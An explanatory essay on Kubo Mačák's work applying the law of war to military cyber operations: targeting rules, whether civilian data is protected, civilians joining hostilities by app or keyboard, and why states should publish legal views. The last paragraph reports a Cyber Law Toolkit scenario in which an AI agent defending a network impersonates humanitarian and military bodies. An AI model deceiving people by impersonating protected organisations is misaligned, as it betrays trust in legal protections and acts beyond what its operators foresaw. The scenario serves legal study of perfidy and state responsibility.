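# Kubo Mačák on the law of war in cyber operations and military AI

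## Mačák's career and his starting point: the law of war already limits cyber operations

Kubo Mačák is Professor of International Law at the University of Exeter. He studies how the law of war applies to military cyber operations and, in more recent work, to artificial intelligence. The law of war, which lawyers usually call international humanitarian law (IHL), limits how belligerents may fight and protects people who take no part in the fighting. States wrote its main treaties, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977, before anyone could use a cyber operation to cut off a foreign city's power. Mačák holds that those treaties and customary rules already cover such an operation.

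Mačák took his first law degree at Charles University in Prague and then three graduate degrees at Oxford, including a doctorate. He has worked at the UN criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and as a clerk to the president of Slovakia's Constitutional Court, according to his University of Exeter staff profile, *Professor Kubo Mačák*. Exeter appointed him lecturer in 2013 and professor in 2023. From 2019 until 2023, he was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes international humanitarian law and assists victims of war, where he contributed to new commentaries on the Geneva Conventions. His team's volume on the Fourth Convention, which protects civilians, came out in late 2025, according to the profile *Kubo Mačák*. He is also General Editor of the Cyber Law Toolkit, a free online resource that applies international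 law to invented cyber incidents.

Mačák's publications from his ICRC years differ in whose views they present. He wrote the 2021 article *Unblurring the lines*, his fullest statement that the law of war already limits cyber operations, in a personal capacity. He also co-wrote posts for the ICRC's blog, some of which defend positions the organisation had held for two decades. He co-edited an ICRC report that mostly records what outside experts told the organisation.

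### The rules in outline

IHL applies only once an armed conflict exists, apart from a few peacetime duties such as training soldiers in the rules and reviewing new weapons. Mačák and Rodenhäuser (2023), in *Towards common understandings*, distinguish international armed conflicts, between states, from non-international ones, between a state and an armed group or between such groups. IHL clearly covers hacking that supports an existing campaign of bombing and shelling. Hacking on its own is harder to classify. Mačák (2021) reports in *Unblurring the lines* that scholars generally accept that a state would start an international armed conflict if its cyber operations had the same effects on another state as bombing. The law is unsettled on operations that disrupt infrastructure without damaging anything.

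Suppose an army at war wants to disable an enemy air-defence radar by hacking the power station that supplies it. The principle of distinction requires the army to distinguish civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only fighters and military objectives. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The radar easily meets both conditions. The power station may also meet them through its use, as long as it powers the radar and disabling it would give the army such an advantage.

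The station probably supplies a town as well, so the attack must also satisfy the principle of proportionality. The army must hold back if it expects incidental civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Indirect effects count, so the planners must consider the water pumps and the hospital that depend on the station's power. They must also take precautions, which means taking constant care to spare civilians, including by checking the target and choosing means that do less harm. The defending side must take precautions too, such as keeping military systems apart from civilian ones. Lawyers call the attacker's duties active precautions and the defender's passive precautions.

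Most of these targeting rules apply only to an "attack", which in IHL means an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Code that destroys a turbine fits this definition because it causes physical damage. States still disagree on whether code that only freezes or wipes a computer does too. The ICRC pressed them on this again in 2026, when, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, it singled out operations that cause non-physical damage, because essential civilian services now depend on digital infrastructure and data.

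Much of the argument about such questions refers to the Tallinn Manual, a study in which independent experts set out how they think international law applies to cyber operations. The first edition appeared in 2013 and an expanded one in 2017. The experts drafted numbered rules and added commentary that records where they disagreed. The Manual does not bind states. Kis Kelemen, in *International armed conflicts in cyberspace*, ranks its authority far below that of documents from the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps codify international law. Mačák often cites the Manual but disagrees with it in places, most of all on whether data counts as an "object".

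### Muskets and malware

Mačák starts from the view that the law of war already limits cyber operations, a consensus that states took a long time to reach. Russia introduced the first UN resolution on information security in 1998, but a UN group of governmental experts agreed only in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 a successor group listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without naming the body of law they come from. Another group named it as international humanitarian law in 2021, adding that it applies only in armed conflict.

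Some governments accept the 2013 sentence but deny that much follows from it. Russia and Nicaragua have described cyberspace as a "de facto" legal vacuum until states conclude a treaty on how the law applies there, and Cuba has taken a similar position. Visek (2025), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, finds that Russia still makes versions of an argument it first made some twenty-five years earlier. Israel's 2021 objection is narrower and concerns customary law, the rules that arise from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. In Israel's view, a customary rule applies to a cyber activity only if the practice behind the rule is closely related to that activity and the states concerned did not have some other domain in mind when they accepted the rule as law.

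Mačák answers that international law contains no general requirement to check whether a rule belongs to a "domain". Lawyers have no agreed definition of a domain and no criteria for sorting activities into one, although military planners find it useful to speak of land, sea, air and cyber domains. Many rules are also too general to be sensibly assigned to a domain. Attacks on civilians, for example, are unlawful whatever the weapon or place, and the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the principles of humanitarian law apply to all forms of warfare and all kinds of weapons. Mačák concludes that existing law in principle covers all human activities, "whether they involve muskets or malware".

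The qualification "in principle" matters because Mačák does not think every rule is relevant to hacking. In his view, that depends on the rule's scope, meaning the persons, times, places and subjects it covers. The duty to feed prisoners of war covers captives, from capture to release, in the places that hold them. It has almost no bearing on cyber operations because of that scope, not because it originated in land warfare. Under the law of the sea, by contrast, a foreign ship loses its right of innocent passage through a coastal state's waters if it acts to interfere with that state's communications. Although this rule is wholly maritime, it applies when a crew hacks those communications from on board.

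This answers Russia's claim of a legal vacuum fairly well, at least for IHL, because a prohibition that covers all weapons needs no new treaty to cover one more. Israel's objection is harder to meet. A customary rule has no authoritative text, so how far it extends depends partly on what states have done and believed. When states dispute how far it extends, pointing to its general wording assumes the answer. The difficulty is probably smaller for the core of IHL than for other customary law, because the ban on attacking civilians has always been general and many states have also accepted it by treaty.

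Mačák takes the same approach to the distinction between combatants and civilians, which Russia has called very difficult, if not impossible, to draw in virtual space. He replies that in an international armed conflict, status depends on membership of the armed forces. Members other than medics and chaplains are combatants, including the staff of US Cyber Command or Israel's Unit 8200. Everyone else is a civilian, and in case of doubt a person counts as one. Combatants may fight without facing prosecution for it, and the enemy may attack them. Mačák also wants cyber units to wear uniform whenever other soldiers must. The Tallinn Manual records the view of some who would drop this requirement where the lack of a uniform could not confuse an attacker. Mačák concedes that a uniform has less practical use a thousand miles from the target, but fears that exceptions based on what is "reasonable"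 would gradually weaken the principle. His answer establishes the legal status of a known person, but it is less useful to a commander who sees only an internet address, which may be closer to the problem Russia meant.

### Does applying the law legitimize cyber war?

Other governments have resisted for a different reason. China has campaigned for the rule of law in cyberspace but, according to *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context*, an article written from a Chinese perspective, it has always avoided the question of which law governs cyber warfare. Behind such reluctance is the worry that setting rules for cyber war implies that it is permitted, and so helps turn a civilian network into a battlefield. The Czech Republic addressed this worry in its 2020 statement, reproduced in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *International humanitarian law (jus in bello)*. It accepted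 that IHL applies, on the understanding that this neither encourages the militarization of cyberspace nor legitimizes cyber warfare.

Mačák and his ICRC colleague Tilman Rodenhäuser reply in a post, *Even 'cyber wars' have limits. But what if they didn't?* (2021), by pointing out that states settled the legal question in Additional Protocol I. States agreed there that nothing in IHL may be read as "legitimizing or authorizing" aggression or any other use of force contrary to the UN Charter. The Charter governs whether a state may use force, and IHL governs how it fights once a conflict has begun. A cyber operation can therefore comply with every rule of IHL and still be an illegal use of force.

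The rest of the post imagines armed conflict in which IHL does not apply in cyberspace. A belligerent could switch off the electricity in enemy cities in winter and work to keep it off. A commander could release malware that he expected to disable hospital computers, and ask what law prohibited it. Self-spreading malware could damage machines in countries with no part in the war, which the ban on indiscriminate attacks now protects in practice. The two lawyers cite studies of prisoners of war to address whether a decent army would do any of this anyway. The studies suggest that states parties to the 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners treated them far better, while captives whom the convention did not protect were treated much more harshly and many died. The lawyers add that without applicable law nobody could prosecute the offenders.

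The Charter clause is a strong answer to the charge of legitimizing war, but it does not address the political worry that governments may grow more comfortable with cyber forces once they have rules for using them. The comparison with prisoners does little to ease that worry either, since a prison camp is easier to inspect than a covert operation on a network. But silence about the rules has not kept armies out of cyberspace. According to a study cited by Mačák and Rodenhäuser, more than 60 states have active-duty cyber forces.

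The worry is right on one legal point, which Mačák raises himself. IHL lets a belligerent attack military objectives and tolerates some incidental civilian harm, and peacetime law has no equivalent of either permission. Some governments, mostly Western, say they will apply IHL to all their military cyber operations, inside and outside armed conflict. Mačák therefore welcomes this promise only as far as it adds restraints. He denies that it can excuse anything, so a state that damages a foreign network in peacetime cannot defend itself by arguing that the network was a military objective.

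Hospitals show why he would welcome the restraints. On 13 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a cyber attack on a major hospital in Brno, in the Czech Republic, forced staff to postpone urgent operations and redirect new acute patients, and held up coronavirus tests for days. Mačák, Rodenhäuser and Gisel (2020), in *Cyber attacks against hospitals and the COVID-19 pandemic*, asked what international law had to offer if a state was behind such an attack, which nobody had alleged in the Brno case. In wartime the answer is simple: belligerents must respect and protect medical facilities at all times. In peacetime no single rule does the job:

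- The ban on the use of force would cover an operation that shut down ventilators and killed patients, but many lesser disruptions fall outside it.
- The ban on intervention requires coercion, meaning an attempt to make the other state change its conduct, and an attacker may have no such aim.
- Sovereignty would cover the disruption of a public hospital if it is a rule that states can break, as France, Germany and the Netherlands hold. The United Kingdom regards it only as a guiding principle.
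- Human rights law might help, but lawyers disagree over whether a state owes such duties to people abroad whom it affects only through a network.

The ICRC itself had by then proposed a voluntary UN norm against harming medical services by cyber means, and the three lawyers supported it. In Mačák's scheme, such a norm can set a stricter standard than the law, but it cannot permit what the law forbids. Breaching the norm alone also doesn't create the legal duty to stop and make reparation that breaching international law does.

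### The report on avoiding civilian harm

Few outsiders know how the people who conduct cyber operations apply IHL, so the ICRC invited practitioners to Geneva on 21 and 22 January 2020 to explain. The group included people who had developed or used military cyber capabilities, staff from global IT companies and threat-intelligence firms, lawyers and academics (Lawson and Mačák 2021, *Executive Summary*). Ewan Lawson, the ICRC's military adviser on cyber, and Mačák prepared the report, *Avoiding Civilian Harm from Military Cyber Operations During Armed Conflicts*, which the ICRC launched on 16 June 2021.

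The experts sorted cyber operations into exploitation, defence and offence. Exploitation means getting into a network and learning about it. It often has to come before an offensive operation, and the preparation may begin before the war. When a force moves from spying to causing effects, it normally replaces its first set of tools, mainly to avoid losing its source of intelligence. The experts wanted the military's targeting procedures and safeguards to apply as soon as anyone considers causing effects. In *Avoiding civilian harm during military cyber operations*, Mačák and Lawson (2021) recommend that states adapt the procedures they already use for bombs and missiles. They also want technical advice in plain language, because the politicians who approve these operations often have little experience of them.

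Harm arises largely because networks connect things in ways the attacker does not see. Malware can spread further than its makers intended, and a failure in one system can bring down another. The defenders' response can also cause harm. Olejnik's *On civilian harms from military cyber operations* quotes an example from the report in which an attacker enters a local power grid only to cut the supply to one military site. The emergency response team sees an intruder, assumes an assault on the whole grid and shuts it down, which cuts power to everyone on the grid.

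One precaution the experts discussed for attackers is "system-fencing", which means writing malware so that it does harm only on systems that match the target. If the target is the controller that runs the cooling in an enemy command bunker, operators first get into the network and record the controller's make, its settings and the equipment attached to it. Programmers then write that description into the malware, which checks each machine it reaches and does not run its harmful part if anything differs. The report's real example is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and was designed to operate only on a particular configuration of Siemens industrial controllers. Fencing lets the attacker direct the malware at a specific military objective, without which a self-spreading program would be an indiscriminate attack. It also limits the effects that planners must weigh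 when they assess proportionality.

A condition that limits where the code runs is only as reliable as the reconnaissance behind it. If a nearby civilian plant uses the same equipment in the same configuration, the code can run there too. The condition also doesn't stop the code from spreading, so civilian owners may still have to find and remove it, without knowing that it would have stayed dormant.

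Other measures also have weaknesses. Geo-fencing confines malware to a range of internet addresses, but Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher and former ICRC cyber adviser, warns that it can go wrong where a range is not one continuous block. A kill switch disables the program after a set time or on command. The experts thought it most reliable to keep a tool under direct human control throughout, although this makes the tool easier to detect.

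Olejnik welcomed the report but doubted that precise attacks would work as neatly as it suggests, and the report's own grid example supports him. The experts had proposed that an attacker who wants to disrupt military logistics at a port should corrupt only the data on particular terminals, ships or containers, and leave civilian shipping alone. Olejnik expects the port to close anyway, because administrators who find an intruder shut systems down as a precaution, as Ireland's health service had recently done.

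For the defending side, Mačák and Lawson list separate military networks, well-protected infrastructure and a map of the dependencies that matter most for restoring service. Olejnik responded "good luck with that!" to the last of these, since organisations very often lack an accurate picture of their own systems. He also noted that the report describes technical safeguards for malware without asking whether armed forces would build them in. Outsiders can hardly find out, because although some states publish their basic targeting procedures, they seldom release details of how they conduct cyber operations in practice.

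## Whether civilian data and civilian hackers are protected from attack

A cyber operation can erase a country's tax records and leave the computers that held them working. The principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilian objects, so whether it protects the records depends partly on whether data is an "object". Most of the experts behind the 2013 Tallinn Manual thought it was not, because data is intangible. In their view, the targeting rules cover deleting data only if the deletion also stops a system from working, and most of them counted a loss of function as damage only if someone would have to replace physical components. Mačák argued in *Military Objectives 2.0* (2015) that data is an object.

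If he is right, an attacker may not target civilian data and must count its expected loss as incidental harm when assessing proportionality. Military data is a lawful target only if it passes the two-part test for a military objective. If he is wrong, the attacker needs no such justification for deleting either kind. Michael Schmitt, the American lawyer who directed the Tallinn Manual project, disagrees with Mačák but agrees about what is at stake. In *Wired warfare 3.0*, Schmitt (2019) names this debate and the one over the meaning of "attack" as the two that will determine how much protection civilians have from cyber operations.

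### What "object" means in a treaty from 1977

The Tallinn majority called the broader view a proposal for future law, probably because no state practice supported it. Mačák replied that practice is only one guide to what a treaty means, so a lack of it does not settle the question. The experts had themselves accepted, without citing any state practice, that hackers who never meet in person could form an organised armed group.

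He also rejected the idea of classing data as a military objective that is not an object, which would have left the Manual's definition unchanged. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I leaves room for such objectives because it introduces its test with the words "in so far as objects are concerned". But lawyers have always understood this other category to be people, and the tests for attacking people, such as whether someone is a combatant, make no sense for data.

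The remaining question was what the word "object" means. The majority had relied on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocols, which describes an object as something "visible and tangible". Mačák looked at what the commentary's writers meant to exclude. A few paragraphs later, they contrast tangible things with the general objective of a military operation, meaning its aim or purpose. The contrast matters because an army that could treat the enemy's aims as a target could justify bombing almost anything that served them. The writers were not thinking about data, and they used the word "computer" only twice in the whole commentary, once to note that a computer's memory could now hold all the law of armed conflict.

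Mačák conceded that the drafters of 1977 did not have data in mind either, so his argument depended on the meaning of "object" being able to change. He relied on a 2009 judgment about navigation rights between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, in which the International Court of Justice held that states which use a generic term in a treaty of continuing duration presumably intend its meaning to evolve. "Object" is generic, and the Protocol has no end date. The equally authentic French and Spanish texts both use *bien*, a word for goods or property, and Quebec's civil code divides *biens* into corporeal and incorporeal ones, though Mačák offered this only as a hint.

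Mačák found a more useful test in the context. Throughout this part of the Protocol, an object is something an army might attack, and so something open to "destruction, capture or neutralization". Data meets this test because an attacker can delete it and an investigator can later establish that it is gone, which is not true of morale. Copying or misusing data would probably not count as harm in this sense.

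Last, he appealed to the treaty's purpose, which is to protect the victims of war better than the Geneva Conventions had done. If the treaty did not cover data, he argued, armies could destroy digital files even where they may not destroy the same files on paper. His main illustration is weaker than this argument. In April 2013 Syrian hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Share prices fell, briefly erasing $136 billion. The harm came from people believing the message, so the incident looks more like a psychological operation, which Mačák leaves outside the targeting rules, than like the destruction of data.

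### Schmitt's riposte and Harrison Dinniss's middle position

Schmitt (2015) replied in the same journal issue with *The Notion of 'Objects' during Cyber Operations*. The paper explains that the Tallinn majority thought the law had not advanced that far, and that nobody could definitively read the existing rules as covering data. This claim concerns the law as it stood in 2013, and states remain free to change that law. Schmitt had scholarly support on the wording, since Yoram Dinstein and Marco Sassòli, two leading writers on IHL, both describe the objects of attack as material and tangible.

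Schmitt also thought the broad reading would forbid too much. Under it, deleting one harmless email or briefly interrupting a television broadcast would be an unlawful attack on a civilian object. Armed forces routinely try to influence civilian populations, sometimes for humane ends such as warning people away from a battle, and he doubted that states would accept a rule that stopped them. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes IHL as a balance between military necessity and humanity, so an appeal to the law's purpose cannot show that a reading is correct merely because it protects civilians more.

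Mačák answered the email example by comparing it to a paper letter. Deliberately burning one civilian's letter would probably also be unlawful, but armies don't complain about this because they don't mount operations to burn one letter. If letters burn when troops shell a post office that the enemy has turned into an outpost, the rule of proportionality determines whether the loss is acceptable. This argument works well for accidental losses but less well for the broadcast, because interrupting it is the purpose of the operation.

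The Cyber Law Toolkit, hosted by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, later suggested a way round that difficulty. *Scenario 12*, its exercise on data, raises the possibility that long and unopposed practice has created a customary exception for propaganda and psychological operations. The exception would make the broad reading easier for armies to accept, but it relies on state practice, which is what Schmitt had asked for.

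Heather Harrison Dinniss, a lawyer at the Swedish National Defence College, agreed with Mačák that an object need not be tangible. She saw no conceptual difference between code inside a machine and poison gas in its canister, which isn't solid either. But in *The Nature of Objects*, Harrison Dinniss (2015) thought it might be useful to separate operational-level data, the code that makes systems run, from content-level data such as documents and records. Other rules already protect some content, including medical records and cultural archives, and people back up content most often. Mačák rejected the division because it would leave out both military logistics data, which an army should be able to attack, and government tax records, which it should not.

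### Deleting a civilian registry

In one incident in the Toolkit's exercise, an armed group deletes all the data held by a state's central registry office, which keeps citizens' records for the census, social benefits, voting and taxation. The deletion could leave the machines working and hurt nobody.

| Reading | Status of the records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn majority, Schmitt | Not an object | The rule of distinction does not forbid the deletion |
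| Harrison Dinniss | Content-level data | Probably outside the rule unless a special protection covers them |
| Mačák | Civilian object | Unlawful, because the records make no contribution to military action |
| ICRC | Essential civilian data | A finding that IHL permits the deletion would be hard to reconcile with its purpose |

Even on the narrowest reading, the group would have a duty to take constant care to spare civilians, though that duty is much vaguer than a ban. Mačák's reading can also weaken the registry's protection, because the records might become a military objective if the army began using them to call up conscripts. The attacker would then have to weigh the damage to benefits and voting against the military gain.

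States disagree on whether civilian data is protected as a civilian object. According to the Toolkit, Denmark, Chile and Israel hold that data is not an object, while Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania extend the protection of civilian objects to civilian data. Biggio and Kastelic found the same division in July 2026, with a further group of states calling for more study. By the end of 2025, 36 states had published formal national positions on how international law applies to cyber activities, and 32 of these discussed IHL. On this point, the UN working group that finished in 2025 only acknowledged that more states had expressed a view. A permanent UN forum took over in 2026.

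The ICRC wants states to agree that the rules on hostilities protect civilian data, and in 2026 it again raised with them how essential services depend on data. It emphasizes "essential" data, which is a more cautious position than Mačák's claim about data in general.

Mačák's reading of the 1987 commentary is more convincing, because the phrase "visible and tangible" addressed a different question. His case for an evolving meaning is also reasonable for states that have joined the Protocol. It is weaker for states bound only by custom, since, as he admits, the treaty rules on interpretation do not strictly apply to custom. He added that the United States must not undermine the Protocol's purpose, because it signed the treaty, though it has not ratified it. Schmitt answered that this duty has ended, because Washington made clear long ago that it would not join. States remain divided, which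 supports Schmitt's view that the law had not reached Mačák's position, but also means that the Tallinn majority's view cannot be treated as settled law.

### Data centres

Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, reports attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine in 2026. A building full of servers is an object under every interpretation of the term, so an army that strikes one has to show that it was a military objective. Milanovic and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*, examine the justifications on the Russian and Ukrainian sides. The ordinary two-part test applies, which Schmitt (2026) restates in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. A centre that runs an army's command software may meet it, even if a bank and a hospital rent space in the same hall.

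The older dispute over whether data is an object also affects how planners assess proportionality. They must count the civilian servers and any injury that follows from the loss of services either way. If data is an object, they must also count the bank's and the hospital's records as civilian property that the strike will destroy, but otherwise they may not have to. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Data Centers at War* that the defender's peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians once war begins.

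### Civilians who join in by phone or keyboard

Mačák took up the protection of people in *Will the centre hold?* (2023), written under his own name while he worked for the ICRC. Civilians have always helped armies, mostly at a distance, by making weapons or supplying food. Now almost anyone with a smartphone can take part in operations, and a government can organise tens of thousands of volunteers within hours. He set out three scenarios based on recent wars:

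- A state encourages civilians to attack enemy targets online, for instance by flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Among his sources is a study of the IT Army of Ukraine, a body of volunteer hackers.
- A state adds a function to a familiar government app so that people can report enemy troops with photographs and locations.
- Private companies defend networks against the enemy's cyber operations or pass on intelligence about them.

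Mačák wrote the shorter article *Civilianization of Digital Operations* (2023) with Vignati, an ICRC adviser on digital warfare. They call people in the second scenario "military sensors" and doubt that such help is purely voluntary. When the state puts a reporting button into an app that people already use, the offer to report leads almost directly to reporting, an effect they call "performative nudging".

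Civilians keep their protection from attack unless they participate directly in hostilities, and then lose it only while they do so. No treaty defines direct participation. Mačák uses the three tests that the ICRC published in guidance in 2009, all of which an act must meet:

- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
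- **Direct causation.** The harm must follow in one causal step, either from the act itself or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- **Belligerent nexus.** The design of the act must be to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

A volunteer who hacks a railway's network to stop trains carrying enemy equipment could meet all three criteria. A company that only hardens its defences or restores its systems after an intrusion does not meet all three. If the company hacks back at the source of the intrusion, it might, although it could argue that it was only defending its own network against unlawful harm.

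### The person with the app

Suppose a woman photographs a column of enemy tanks passing her village and uploads the picture, which the army combines with thousands of others to build a general view of enemy movements. On Mačák's reading, she has not participated directly in hostilities. Her report is too general to reach the threshold of harm, and too many decisions separate it from any strike. He compares her to a villager who answers questions from passing soldiers. Experts consulted by the ICRC generally agreed that such a villager was not participating directly.

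The next day an artillery unit asks through the app for the exact position of a gun it is about to shell, and she sends the coordinates. This time she meets all three tests, because her message is an essential part of a specific attack and is designed to help one side against the other. If she had sent the same location only so that her neighbours could flee, the third test would fail.

Other lawyers would count much more information sharing as direct participation in hostilities. The 2017 Tallinn Manual lists gathering information on enemy operations by cyber means and passing it to one's own forces as an unambiguous example. Mačák finds this far too broad because it could make a target of a refugee who tells camp officials where the soldiers were, or of an air traffic controller who reports approaching warplanes. France and Germany support his narrower view, since both refer to tactical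 information for the purposes of an attack.

The line he draws is hard to apply because it depends on what the army does with the message. The woman may not know whether a gun crew is waiting for her report, and an enemy soldier who sees her holding up a phone certainly does not. Mačák says that a soldier in doubt must presume she is protected, but the Tallinn experts split over whether such a presumption exists.

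If she does meet the tests, the enemy may attack her with any lawful weapon, not only by cyber means. If the enemy captures her, she has no right to prisoner-of-war status, and its courts may try her for acts that a soldier could commit with immunity. On the dominant view, IHL gives civilians no right to fight but does not forbid it, so she has not committed a war crime. The enemy may attack her only while she is participating, and Mačák holds that her participation ends when she has sent the message, even if the picture stays on her phone. An attack must also be proportionate, and if the attacker could gain a similar advantage with less civilian harm, it must do so.

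These limits complicate Mačák's warning, because the enemy will seldom have a lawful chance to attack a civilian who loses protection only while she sends a message. France said in 2019 that the targeting of civilian hackers was marginal because attackers are hard to identify. Mačák answers that identification has improved and that soldiers have already targeted civilians suspected of reporting positions by phone. The greater danger is therefore probably that armies will read the law more loosely than he does, or that soldiers will guess who sent a message, and that civilians who sent nothing will die.

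### What a state may ask of its citizens

Some scholars argue that a state breaches the principle of distinction whenever it uses civilians to fight. Mačák considers the argument powerful but cannot find a precise legal basis for such a general duty, so he relies on narrower duties. A state that encourages civilians to give up their protection acts in tension with its duties of constant care and passive precautions. It must also do everything feasible to keep children under 15 out of the fighting, which could mean setting age limits on an app that a child might mistake for a game. Under human rights law, asking unwitting people in a battle zone for targeting information would most likely violate their right to life. Beyond these duties, he recommends that states involve civilians in cyber hostilities as little as possible and tell them plainly what they risk.

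A government under invasion has a serious answer to this, because it may have too few soldiers to watch its whole sky, and a citizen's report of an incoming drone can save lives. It could instead conscript its volunteers, as the law allows, which would give them immunity from prosecution and prisoner-of-war status. But the law lets the enemy attack soldiers at almost any time, even asleep, while civilians may be attacked only while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Conscription could therefore put someone who reports one drone a month in more physical danger.

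Mačák's own reasoning gives such a government considerable freedom to ask civilians for help. He compares the less dangerous kinds of help to volunteer firefighting. If the state gives volunteers accurate information and takes reasonable steps to reduce the risk, human rights law would hardly stop it from asking, especially when professionals are scarce. The duty to protect civilians from military operations also covers only what is feasible, and an invaded state can do less than a secure one. His case is strongest when the volunteers are children or do not know what they are joining, and weaker when the volunteer is an informed adult whose country has few alternatives. He does not claim that the law forbids her government to ask.

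The ICRC itself has since published a joint report on the subject with the Geneva Academy, a centre for the study of humanitarian law and human rights. According to Digital Watch's *ICRC and Geneva Academy publish joint report on civilian involvement*, the report draws on wide research and expert consultations and covers the obligations of both civilian hackers and states. A volunteer who joins the hostilities therefore has to respect limits on what he attacks, whatever his government has encouraged him to do. The report also recommends ways for technology companies and humanitarian organisations to keep civilians out of the fighting and reduce the harm to them.

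## Why Mačák wants states to say what the law is

When Mačák and Schmitt first argued over whether civilian data is an object, hardly any government had publicly stated its view. Scholars can propose a reading, but states make international law, through treaties or through custom, which depends on their legal beliefs as well as their conduct. States keep most of their cyber operations secret, so custom can hardly develop if they also keep their legal views to themselves.

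### Norms in place of rules

In *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* (2017), Mačák asked whether this reluctance amounted to a crisis. Proposals for a general treaty had failed, from a French charter for the internet in 1996 to the codes of conduct that Russia, China and some Central Asian states put to the UN in 2011 and 2015. Governments also passed up obvious chances to state their legal views. The US Defense Department, for example, gave cyber operations a chapter in its 2015 Law of War Manual but avoided almost every unsettled question, including the rules on targeting. When diplomats did agree on standards, they called them "norms" and made them voluntary. A UN expert group recommended eleven such norms in 2015, and at a summit that September the American and Chinese presidents welcomed its report without committing to any of the norms.

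States' agreement in general terms hid a good deal of disagreement. They accept that people have the same rights online as offline, yet the United States and Sweden have supported Tor, software for using the internet anonymously, while China bans it. All the Tallinn Manual's experts considered Stuxnet a use of force, but no state had called it one, not even Iran, which described attacks on its nuclear facilities as "nuclear terrorism" and a grave violation of the UN Charter's principles.

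Companies and academics put forward rules where states had not. In 2014 Microsoft proposed six norms for governments, including one that they should report software flaws to the manufacturer instead of stockpiling them. By 2017 it wanted a treaty, which it called a Digital Geneva Convention. The Tallinn experts presented their rules, 95 in the first edition and 154 in the second, as customary law that already bound states. Mačák thought some of their positions were so novel that it was unclear whether the experts were interpreting the law or developing it.

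He still welcomed these projects. They could serve as "norm-making laboratories", in which states examine a proposal and decide whether to endorse it. He pointed to Antarctica, where states adopted non-binding conservation measures in the 1960s and 1970s and then a binding environmental protocol in 1991. Nuclear safety developed similarly. After the first nuclear power plant opened in 1954, states relied for three decades on non-binding standards, mostly from the International Atomic Energy Agency, before they wrote conventions.

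Mačák admits that states, not outsiders, drove both of those processes. The comparison is also weaker because the first nuclear conventions followed within months of the Chernobyl disaster. Rules on cyber operations are hard to agree because they would restrict how states spy on or fight one another, which neither the Antarctic protocol nor the safety conventions did.

Mačák wanted states first to publish their views on how existing law applies. They should then overcome their aversion to treaties, starting with agreements between two states and eventually negotiating wider ones. The wider treaties would settle definitions first, then address threats that harm everyone, such as botnets (networks of private computers that criminals have infected and control). He thought the time was right partly because governments had become more confident about identifying attackers, as when the United States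 blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony.

He also had evidence that states were choosing to stay silent. More than 50 of them commented on the draft of the second Tallinn Manual, which has 154 rules, in private consultations that the Dutch foreign ministry helped to run. This showed that these governments had legal opinions, but the comments stayed secret and so could not contribute to customary law.

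### The glass house

By 2019 Mačák had a fuller explanation for states' silence, which he called the glass house dilemma. Powerful states usually want permissive rules, while weak states want restrictive ones. But in cyberspace the states with the strongest offensive capabilities also tend to depend most on computers, so the same government wants both freedom to attack and strict rules to protect itself.

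Mačák's example was the United Kingdom, whose National Cyber Security Centre accused Russian military intelligence in October 2018 of attacks "in flagrant violation of international law" without naming a rule that Russia had broken. Earlier that year, the Attorney General had set out the British view that sovereignty is not a binding rule. That view gave British hackers more legal freedom, but it also removed the most obvious legal complaint against Russian hackers.

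Mačák now thought a global treaty unlikely in the near future. Technology changes quickly, compliance would be hard to verify, and states might need a shock before they negotiated. This made the work of non-state groups more important, because it gave governments detailed proposals to react to. Several countries had drawn on the San Remo Manual of 1994, an expert text on naval warfare, in their own military manuals, and the United States told the International Court of Justice that most of it reflected customary law. Mačák saw even Britain's rejection of the Tallinn Manual's view on sovereignty as a sign of that manual's influence, because it led Britain to publish a legal position that it might not otherwise have published.

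That last point is hard to disprove because it counts both acceptance and rejection as success, but it holds if the aim is only to make states speak. Tsagourias, another international lawyer writing in the same symposium, gave the experts a smaller role. He considered the Tallinn Manuals important but not central, because states control how rules emerge.

A more uncomfortable criticism concerns the experts' claim to be neutral. *Cyber Insecurity and the Politics of International Law*, an ESIL essay by Sander, describes how lawyers who interpret existing law base their authority on being objective and independent, which the accepted rules of interpretation seem to guarantee. The essay draws on Jean d'Aspremont's remark that lawyers like to manage the world's problems while denying that they act as legislators. Mačák's case for treating data as an object is open to this criticism, because he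 chose between readings that the text allowed and his choice has large consequences for armies. His call for states to decide such questions openly partly answers it.

### The Toolkit and the Handbook

The Cyber Law Toolkit, which he edits, is a laboratory of this kind. Each scenario presents invented facts, often divided into several incidents, and links them to real cases. The legal analysis covers the relevant rules one at a time and notes where states or experts disagree. A checklist at the end lists questions for government lawyers to ask about a similar event. The project's partners include the University of Exeter, the CCDCOE and the Czech national cyber security agency.

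Outside authors can submit scenarios for the annual update. *Cyber Law Toolkit releases 2026 update and opens call for new scenarios* (Maddern 2026) describes three additions, which brought the numbering to 39. In one, an AI agent defending a network during an international armed conflict impersonates humanitarian and military bodies. The analysis covers whether this breaks the rules on protected signs and on perfidy, which means harming an enemy by gaining and then betraying their trust in a legal protection. It also covers whether a state can escape responsibility because it did not foresee what the agent would do. Another scenario concerns how far a state must separate its military and civilian networks in peacetime.

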